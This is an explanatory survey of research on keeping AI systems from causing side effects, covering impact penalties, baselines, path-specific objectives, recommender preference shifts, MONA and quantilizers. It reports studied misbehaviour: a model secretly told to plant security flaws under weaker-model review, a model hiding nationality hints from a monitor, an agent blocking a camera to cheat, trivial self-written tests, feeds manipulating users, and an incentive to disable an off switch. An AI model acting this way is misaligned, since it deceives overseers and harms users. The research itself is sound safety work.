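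Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general formula that covers most published versions:

$$R'(s_t)=R(s_t)-\lambda\, d(s_t,b_t)$$

R is the task reward in situation s_t, and b_t is the baseline, the state of the world used for comparison. The deviation measure d is the distance between s_t and b_t, and λ sets how much that distance counts. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and λ is 3, the straight route scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the robot takes the detour, which scores 4. A robot that earns 50 points for an omelette still breaks the eggs because the reward outweighs the penalty, whereas a ban on irreversible changes would have stopped it from cooking.

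### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline for measuring change is the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how this baseline can fail when the world changes by itself. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot is penalized if the sushi is eaten, because that differs from the starting state, so it takes the dish off the belt before the customer can have it.

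Another option is to compare the world with how it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns 50 points for lifting it off. Without the robot, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 3 points per step and 15 steps remain, the robot loses 45 points by keeping the vase safe. It can avoid most of that penalty by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own earlier effects like this is called *offsetting*.

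The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. This comparison can miss delayed harm. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase. The robot therefore has to simulate the future with and without each action at the moment it acts.

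*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the stepwise baseline fails even with such simulations. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open counts as no further change. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. It would have a reason if the baseline were inaction since the start.

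The robot should close the door, which it opened only to reach the shop, but it should not undo the rescue, which was the point of the task. Neither baseline distinguishes the means from the goal, so each gives the wrong result in one of the two cases.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend using inaction since the start as the baseline and rewarding the robot for every moment the task remains done. The robot would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state, and that a robot that keeps receiving reward for a finished task has a reason to resist being switched off. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting could also outweigh other harms that follow the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to protect the consequences of reaching the goal while allowing the robot to undo everything else. Someone has to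 supply the diagram, and they leave tasks without a clear goal as an open problem.

### Measuring the change

A simple measure of deviation is whether the robot could still return to the baseline. This penalizes irreversible actions, but the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task requires something irreversible, the robot incurs the full penalty anyway and has no reason to avoid further damage.

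Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible states become harder to reach:

$$d(s,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\big(\rho(b,x)-\rho(s,x),\,0\big)$$

N is the number of states, and ρ(s, x) is the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the robot is already in x and 0 if it can never get there. If the robot can get there eventually, ρ can be defined either to shrink with the number of steps needed or to stay at 1.

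Suppose a room contains ten vases, each intact or broken, and the penalty is the fraction of possible states that are permanently ruled out. Breaking one vase rules out half of the states, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second rules out half of those that remain, bringing the total to 0.75. Each broken vase increases the penalty, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which could correct this.

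*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, counts goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which the robot doesn't pursue but should remain able to pursue. If Q_i(s, a) is the most the robot could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the robot maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

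Suppose the robot has three auxiliary rewards and could earn 10 under each if it waited. Breaking the vase lowers the first to 4 and leaves the others at 10. The fraction is 6/30 = 0.2, so λ must be above 10 to outweigh the 2 points that the straight route gains. If moving barely affects the three values, the detour adds almost no penalty.

The auxiliary rewards need not have anything to do with vases. Turner and colleagues created each one by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1, and as few as five such rewards were enough. To see why this can work, suppose a room has ten positions and one vase. The robot can reach 20 states while the vase is intact, but only ten after breaking it. The state with the highest random reward is equally likely to have the vase intact or broken, so each auxiliary reward has a 50% chance of detecting the breakage. The chance that none of the five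 detects it is 1 in 32.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would let someone switch the robot off, disabling the switch increases the reward the robot can get under almost any reward function, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every difference also discourages some desirable changes.

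The *future-task* method from 2020 starts from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the robot to do something else later. It rewards the robot for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goals. For a goal n steps away, the extra reward is proportional to γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. To stop the robot from seizing the sushi for some future sushi task, the method also calculates the distance n′ that would remain if the robot had done nothing, and uses whichever distance is longer:

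$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$$

With γ = 0.99, a goal that would have been 10 steps away earns 0.904, even if the robot is now only 5 steps away. If the robot's actions have put the goal 20 steps away, it earns 0.818. A goal that would have become impossible anyway earns nothing, whether or not the robot keeps it possible, so the robot has no reason to save the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method gives no incentive for such interference in worlds without randomness. In those worlds, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

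### Results in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of a few squares. In one gridworld, the robot must push a box out of its way, and it jams the box in a corner if it takes the shortest route. The table shows the results for relative reachability when ρ shrinks with distance.

| Baseline | Leaves sushi alone | Keeps rescued vase off the belt | Avoids jamming the box |
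|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction since the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In two of these rooms, a badly chosen penalty led the robot to cause harm that an ordinary robot mostly avoided. The stepwise baseline passed all three tests, but no test included a door that needed closing. A robot penalized only for permanent losses also passed all three with the baseline of inaction since the start, because lifting a vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty. With the simple reversibility measure, the robot jammed the box under every baseline.

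The researchers set the size of the penalty, λ, by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best *performance*, a score that included the harm and that the robot never saw. Someone therefore had to observe the harm to choose λ. In their 2020 experiments, they avoided this by using the largest weight on future tasks at which the robot still earned the full task reward, so they needed to observe only that reward.

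Those later experiments included a puzzle in which a robot collects coins and can jam boxes. With two coins and two boxes, an ordinary robot caused two side effects per run, and a robot with the exact future-task reward caused none. With three of each, the exact calculation ran out of memory. Estimating the reward with a neural network instead reduced side effects from three per run to about one, but those robots only had to earn 90% of the full task reward.

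### Tuning the penalty in SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. A robot adds or removes patterns of cells, or walks to an exit, and can destroy other patterns in the process. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes side effects as "a large and unsolved problem" and calls for more research before applying impact measures to large, changing worlds.

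*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. With only one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent completed the tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of efficiency. This is the best evidence that the method can work outside small gridworlds.

Tuning a side-effect penalty in SafeLife can also fail to produce an agent that scores better than one that does nothing. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports trials of many values of the penalty weight λ on three tasks. Agents earned 75 points for full task reward and up to 25 for speed, and lost 200 times their measured side effects. An agent that did nothing scored zero, and on the pattern-creation task every trained agent scored lower.

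Removing patterns was easier, and agents with a small λ earned good overall scores. Raising λ towards 0.35 made the agents worse at the task without making them safer. Side effects fell towards zero only above about 0.35, where task performance collapsed. On the navigation task, no value of λ reliably taught agents to avoid fragile patterns and walk through sturdy ones instead. These trials show that, for a given penalty and training method, there may be no λ that makes agents both safe and useful. They don't refute attainable utility preservation, since other penalties may behave differently.

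Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be so narrow that a designer skips over it, going from a robot that does nothing to one that does damage. In the 2019 gridworlds, finishing a run reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so reaching the goal incurred a penalty of λ and earned 1 − λ. The robot earned 0.33 for reaching the goal at the default λ of 0.67, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

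### A penalty that adjusts to observed harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address this problem by changing λ while the system runs. They also replace the auxiliary Q-values, which are hard to compute for a language model, with scores from any set of reviewers. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between each reviewer's score for that action and for a cautious default action. After each decision, λ changes by

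$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\eta(\ell-\alpha)$$

where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is a step size. This is almost the same rule as the price on a measured cost in a constrained Markov decision process. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default action is harmless.

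The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough fix was the default. Half the time, Sonnet had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it with four random files from the project.

| Selection rule | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
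|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Adjusted penalty, α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Adjusted penalty, α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but at the 5% target it solved only seven more problems than the default. The symmetric penalty may be partly responsible. If a reviewer gives the default a score of 0.6, a fix that scores 0.9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 0.3, even though the reviewer prefers the first.

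Another test compared the adjusted penalty with a fixed λ in a simulated landscape where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In the example runs, the agent with the adjusted penalty did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when the penalty let it explore nearly twice as much ground. The adjustment made the agent cautious at better times but did not reduce total harm.

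The method can use noisy or late reports of harm, but without any reports λ falls to zero, as it did when nobody reported the broken vase. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a λ of 1 would reach zero after 67 problems with no reports. Overman and Bayati also say the method suits a steady rate of violations better than very rare catastrophes.

### Tools that declare their effects

Irreversible changes are easier to identify in software than in kitchens and streets, because programmers often know which commands can't be undone. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool is labeled *read*, *write* or *destructive*. A read changes nothing, a write makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive call can't be taken back. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because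 the recipients may have read it. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call.

Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 53% of the office tasks. In 498 tasks, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and it changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. After training on examples of good behaviour, it completed 99%, made no destructive calls without confirmation, and changed no unrelated items.

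The habit carried over poorly to new tools. In an online shop that was not in the training data, the trained model completed 83% of tasks, up from 74%, but its unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The model seems to have learned which office tools need confirmation rather than the general rule. It had seen only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not their declared effects. Another copy, trained with the effects written into the descriptions and with some tools renamed, still took 19 unconfirmed actions, and the difference from 24 could be chance.

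The surrounding software could enforce the rule without relying on the model, by refusing any destructive call that the user hasn't confirmed. That works only if the declarations are accurate. A general command line can list files or erase them, so a single label for it would be too strict or too lax. Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm. Deleting a temporary file is permanent but usually welcome, while someone can correct a wrong delivery address but may notice it too late.

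### Effects on other people's plans

Most impact measures count what the *robot* could still do, but people with different abilities may have to live with the result. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term for whoever uses the room next. When the robot finishes in state s, it receives

$$\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s)$$

where each V is a guess about how well other people could do from that state, P(V) is its probability, and α₂ sets how much the robot cares.

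This method was compared with one based on future tasks, in which the robot imagines doing the next person's task itself. The table shows how the robot's behaviour changes the number of steps the next person needs.

| Kitchen scenario | Ordinary robot | Imagines itself next | Considers the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge left open | Can't finish | No change | No change |
| Peanut traces, next cook allergic | Can't finish | Can't finish | No change |
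| Salt needed by a shorter cook | Can't finish | 1 more step | No change |
| Oven needs preheating | No change | 2 fewer steps | 2 fewer steps |

The robot that imagines itself as the next user only wipes the kitchen down, because it has no allergy, and it may put the salt on a shelf that only it can easily reach. The considerate robot takes one extra step in most scenarios and two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen.

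The formula also rewards help that nobody asked for, such as turning on the oven. A designer who wants only to prevent harm can remove the credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start. Too much concern for others can also be wasteful. In another simulated world, raising α₂ led the robot to carry materials for the next worker, which reduced its own reward so much that the average reward of the two fell.

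Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can harm other people if it guesses wrong about them. Different people's rewards also may not be on the same scale, so somebody has to decide how one person's lost hour compares with another's allergic reaction. A penalty on physical change avoids these questions because it ignores who is affected by the change.

### Effects on what people believe

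A robot can cause trouble by changing what people know, even if it leaves every object intact. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives the example of changing someone's password, which locks them out of their account.

In their experiments, a person can't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot at work. A robot that optimizes only for its task puts all the kitchenware in one cupboard. The person looks for the dishes in their usual place and loses 7 points searching, or never finds them if the person checks only one cupboard. A robot that considers the person's wellbeing but assumes they can see everything moves the utensils to a cupboard closer to the person, who then wastes a step looking in the old one. A robot that accounts for the person's limited view returns everything to its original place and loses 4 points by doing so.

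True beliefs can be harmful too. In one scenario, if the robot leaves a cupboard open, the person sees food inside, eats it and gets sick because it has expired. The robot prevents this by closing the cupboard. Throwing the food away would be a better solution, but the experiment tested only whether the robot avoided making matters worse.

The researchers wrote the simulated people's habits by hand. The robot avoids creating a false belief only if it predicts that the belief will reduce the person's reward, so a chatbot trained this way could still leave a user with a comforting false belief. Penalizing every change in a person's beliefs would be no better, since it would discourage a robot from telling someone that the floor is wet.

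### Driving, where inaction is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car on a winding road. If the robot is penalized only for changes relative to what would happen if it did nothing, it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash without steering and the coffee would spill anyway.

Penalizing gains as well as losses creates a worse problem. Suppose the auxiliary values would total 1 if the car did nothing and crashed, and 100 if it steered to stay on the road. Turner and colleagues' formula divides the change of 99 by the inaction total of 1, then multiplies the result by λ. With λ = 0.67, the car loses about 66 points for avoiding the crash.

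The usual reply is to define inaction as something sensible, such as staying in lane at a steady speed. That works on an ordinary stretch of road, but the lane may be blocked. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline need not be safe, because it is meant to show what would happen by default, so that the robot isn't blamed for harm it didn't cause. This makes sense for a robot that finds a vase already falling, but less sense for a driver who has accepted control of the car, because a crash caused by inaction would be the driver's fault.

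### Chaotic worlds, where every action matters

In a chaotic system, tiny disturbances grow into large ones. A robot that crosses a garden changes the air currents, and weeks later the weather differs from what it would have been. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty on such differences either stops the robot from moving or has to be so weak that it permits real damage.

One response is to describe the world more coarsely, for instance by recording whether the vase is broken and ignoring the position of every air molecule. This helps, although even a coarse description may include whether it rained. Another response, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. If it rains on 30% of days whether or not the robot crosses the garden, two independently simulated futures will differ in whether it rains on 42%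 of days. The probability of rain is the same either way, so comparing probabilities gives a penalty of zero.

Comparing probabilities can also miss damage the robot causes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room in which a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. A robot could stop the visitor whenever this was about to happen and break the vase itself equally often on other occasions, leaving the overall probability unchanged. To detect this, the robot would have to compare its behaviour with what would have happened on each particular occasion, and they don't know how to do that outside a simulation.

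Measuring changes in the robot's ability to pursue goals also reduces the problem, because a different pattern of clouds leaves that ability about the same for most goals, whereas a hurricane changes it. Turner and colleagues' results in SafeLife support this, because SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, which is chaotic.

### Feeds, where every ranking changes something

A recommender has to put some post at the top, so it has no equivalent of doing nothing. The baseline could be switching the feed off, but then every ranking would count as a large change, and the penalty would be little help in choosing between them.

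A chronological feed is a more useful baseline. People choose which accounts to follow, so a list of those accounts' latest posts partly reflects their own choices. It reflects those choices less than a living room does, because the ranking has already influenced whom people follow and what authors write.

Suppose chronological order earns 4 points per session, as rule 4 did in the example of the ten ranking rules, and rule 10 earns 10. A stepwise baseline penalizes the feed only when it switches. The feed recovers even a 60-point penalty after ten sessions, and can then use rule 10 indefinitely without further penalty. A fixed chronological baseline penalizes the difference in every session, so a penalty above 6 points per session keeps the feed on rule 4.

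The fixed baseline still doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste. A reaction that makes one tonne of poison would score better than an equally productive one that makes two tonnes of oxygen. Similarly, a feed penalized for each post it moves would receive the same penalty for promoting ten scams as for promoting ten helpful answers, so it would promote whichever earned more clicks.

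They reply that the deviation measure could reflect how good or bad each change is, but add that specifying those values is an unsolved problem. For a feed, the natural choice would be to measure effects on viewers' plans and beliefs, as in the kitchen experiments. The robot in those experiments could work out that a missing salt shaker would stop the next cook from finishing. A feed trained on clicks has no comparable model of how an hour of videos affects a viewer's sleep or savings, so its designers would have to get that information elsewhere.

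## Removing the incentive to cause a harm

The designers of a feed may not know how many clicks a change in someone's political views is worth, so they can't set a sensible penalty for it. They may still be able to remove the incentive to change those views by training the feed so that changing them doesn't increase its reward.

Most of this research is about recommender systems, because a user's tastes affect how many clicks a feed can get. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to shift the tastes of simulated users.

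### Causal diagrams and incentives

A *causal influence diagram* shows the system's action, its reward and the variables in between, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. In a diagram of a feed, one arrow runs from the posts shown (the action) to the user's tastes, and another from tastes to clicks (the reward). The feed has an *instrumental control incentive* over tastes if influencing them is a way to earn more reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through tastes, to the reward. Whether the incentive exists depends on the size and direction of the effects, since changing tastes might lower clicks.

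*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that the designer can do little to stop posts from influencing people's opinions, because they do so whatever the reward is. But the designer can remove the incentive to exert this influence by changing the reward so that it no longer depends on the altered opinions, for instance by rewarding the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts.

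### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea into a general training method. The designer first names the *delicate* part of the world, which the system should not use as a means to earn reward. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs may be an example.

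The designer then chooses a default behaviour, such as recommending posts at random, and predicts how the delicate part would develop under it. Each action gets a score that combines this prediction with the action's real effects on everything else:

$$\text{ordinary: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_a)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{path-specific: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

U is the total reward, a is the action, and ā is the default action. Z_a is the delicate part as it would be after a, and Z_ā is the same part as it would be after ā.

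Suppose a feed serves a user for two weeks and earns a point per click. In week 1 it can show familiar, useful or angry posts. Useful posts make the user visit more often in week 2, while angry posts give the user a taste for more of them. In week 2 the feed shows whichever posts earn the most points.

| Posts in week 1 | Week 1 clicks | Week 2 clicks | Ordinary score | Week 2 clicks with default tastes | Path-specific score |
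|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Useful | 5 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Angry | 5 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 11 |

With ordinary training, the system learns to show the angry posts. With the path-specific objective, it learns to show the useful ones, because the objective leaves out the 4 extra clicks that come from a changed taste but counts the 2 that come from extra visits. The designer has to declare tastes off limits but doesn't have to decide how bad a taste for anger is.

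The fifth column is hard to fill in for real users, because nobody can observe a user who has seen the angry posts but still has the tastes they would have had without them. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Even a rough prediction of the default tastes removes the incentive, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on what the system does.

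Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test shows how the method differs from a penalty on change. An agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long route and 10 by a short one, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores the short route as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. They consider this an advantage in many settings, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't seek. However, the objective also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

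### Learners that change their own inputs

Training only on the immediate reward is another way to hide from a learner what it would gain by changing users. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, which lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to change users in a way that brings more reward later, so a learner trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate.

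Simple training passed this test. The researchers then tried *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, it often produced learners that cooperated. A learner that cooperated in the previous round starts the next one a point ahead, so it is more likely to be copied. Q-learning, another common algorithm, failed in three runs out of five without any copying. It usually repeated its previous choice, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards. An engineer could therefore bring back an unwanted incentive by changing the training algorithm, even without changing the reward.

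Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which users grow more interested in any topic they are shown and return more often if they like it. Population-based training made the feed's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may look safe in such tests. The researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused earlier. This mostly worked in the small tests but failed in the simulated feed.

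Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in the same simulated feed, using them to decide which learners to copy. The simulated users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users come to like whatever they see.

### Estimating and penalizing shifts in preference

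In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users choosing from lists of posts. The network learned to infer each user's preferences from past choices and to predict how a different recommender would alter them. It did this almost as well as a calculation given the simulation's true rules, although the researchers had to assume how preferences lead to choices.

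They then scored each recommender's posts by the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and "natural" preferences, which are those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They trained the penalized recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally. A short-horizon recommender considers only the next choice, while a long-horizon one also considers later choices.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
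|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by driving users towards preferences that made their choices easier to predict. The posts users ended up with had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommender had the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum. More usefully, the penalty still worked when training used only the learned model of users. The sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

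Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a world that rewards manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often real feeds shift preferences. Their objective also gives some credit for clicks that come from changed tastes, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. In the two-week example, suppose a user whose tastes hadn't changed would give angry posts only 5 clicks in week 2. Angry posts then score a total of 15 + 10 + 10 = 35 on the three measures, and useful posts score 39. If the new taste for anger produced 15 clicks in week 2 instead of 10, angry posts would score 40 and overtake useful posts, while the path-specific score for angry posts would still be 11.

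### Shortening the training horizon

A feed trained only on this week's clicks can't learn to change users' tastes to get more clicks next week. In the two-week example, it would show the familiar posts, which earn 6 now. It would also pass up the useful posts, because training on a short horizon leaves out all later benefits, including legitimate ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a short-horizon system can't learn them. Others are possible at once but increase the total reward only later. In one example, a user named Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, becomes a conspiracy theorist, and rates each later one at +100. His ratings total −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three,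 so only a system that looks at least three steps ahead gains by showing them.

A short horizon, however, encourages clickbait, which earns clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon can discourage it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Short horizons are already common. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an industry habit of showing whatever a user is most likely to engage with briefly, and *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, describes the same short-horizon pressure in chatbot training.

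In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to keep the safety of a short horizon without making the system short-sighted. They score each step in training by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. What happens afterwards does not affect the score. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

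In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out each applicant's nationality, and then decided on them using only the summaries. Ordinary training taught it to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to catch the hints. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this. But when approval of the summary depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the hints reappeared.

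The method therefore depends on who gives the approval and what they are asked. An overseer who judges whether angry posts serve the user well might reject them, but one asked only how many clicks the posts will bring next week would restore the incentive that the short horizon removed.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with approval supplied by a trained model. The task is to push one box into a hole, and an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of runs, and MONA with perfect approval produced none. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to cheat, and Heath's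 training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals. Heath suggests feeds as a future use and says the main difficulty would be finding an approval signal that reflects real value to users.

MONA also can't prevent harm that earns reward within a single step. A flattering answer gets a thumbs-up immediately, so Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not solve sycophancy.

### Harms that are by-products

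These methods remove the reward an agent gains from a harm, so they don't prevent the many harms that are only side effects of earning reward. The vase robot earns 6 points on the straight route because the route is short. If the vase doesn't slow it down, scoring the route as if the vase stayed intact still gives 6, and the robot breaks the vase. The coding agent that empties a source file does gain from the harm, because the empty file stops a second run from merging the same content twice. Scoring its script as if the file were still full would remove that advantage. Lost sleep is more like the broken vase, since a feed earns clicks from late viewing and not from the tiredness that follows.

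A harm that the system could use as a means can also happen as a side effect. If angry posts earned 8 clicks in week 1 instead of 5, their path-specific score would be 8 + 6 = 14, and the feed would choose them for those immediate clicks. The user would still acquire a taste for anger, and in week 2 the feed would respond to that taste by showing angry posts.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political preferences might qualify, because these already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no general way to prove stability. Researchers who developed the diagrams also agreed, in reply to the Alignment Forum critique *Counterfactual control incentives*, that having no incentive to control something doesn't make it safe from the system's influence.

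### Choosing what to protect

The designer also has to know which variables belong in the diagram. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that protecting one variable achieves little if another acts as a proxy for it. A feed that gains nothing from changing a user's opinions could still gain from changing which accounts the user follows, and the opinions might change too.

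The default is also hard to estimate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* points out that a feed that rarely shows a user some category collects little evidence about whether the user would like it. Logs from such a feed are poor evidence of the tastes the user would have developed without the feed.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) also concludes that a recommender example from this literature casts doubt on how reliable analysis with these diagrams is. The paper considers whether the system would change its recommendations if people responded to them differently. On one plausible reading it would, which suggests that it is steering people towards a goal.

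### Influence that people want

People use tutors and therapists to be changed. If a designer treats a student's interest in mathematics as delicate, a tutoring system gets no credit for the extra work the student does out of new enthusiasm. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive is at least milder than rewarding the system for keeping people as they are, because people can still change their minds in response to good arguments.

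Judging a system by the preferences someone would have had without it can also lead to harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An assistant scored by that ambition earns reward for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he becomes.

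Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including scoring by a person's initial, natural or final preferences. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allowed influence only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In the conspiracy example, Bob's two versions disagree, so the system may do nothing at all. They add that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, so the designer has to decide from outside the model which changes in a person are welcome.

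## Staying close to trusted behaviour

Impact penalties and path-specific objectives both require someone to say what deserves protection. A designer who can't do that may still believe that how people or older systems now do the job causes tolerable harm on average. The designer doesn't have to know which actions cause the harm. If a new system stays close enough to this existing behaviour, the *base policy*, its average harm should stay tolerable too. Methods differ in how they measure closeness, and some measures permit far more harm than others.

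### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions the base policy might take by task reward. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to the same probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. A maximizer might find a scheme that crashes the market. People rarely make trades that crash it, so a quantilizer based on human trades would rarely do so either.

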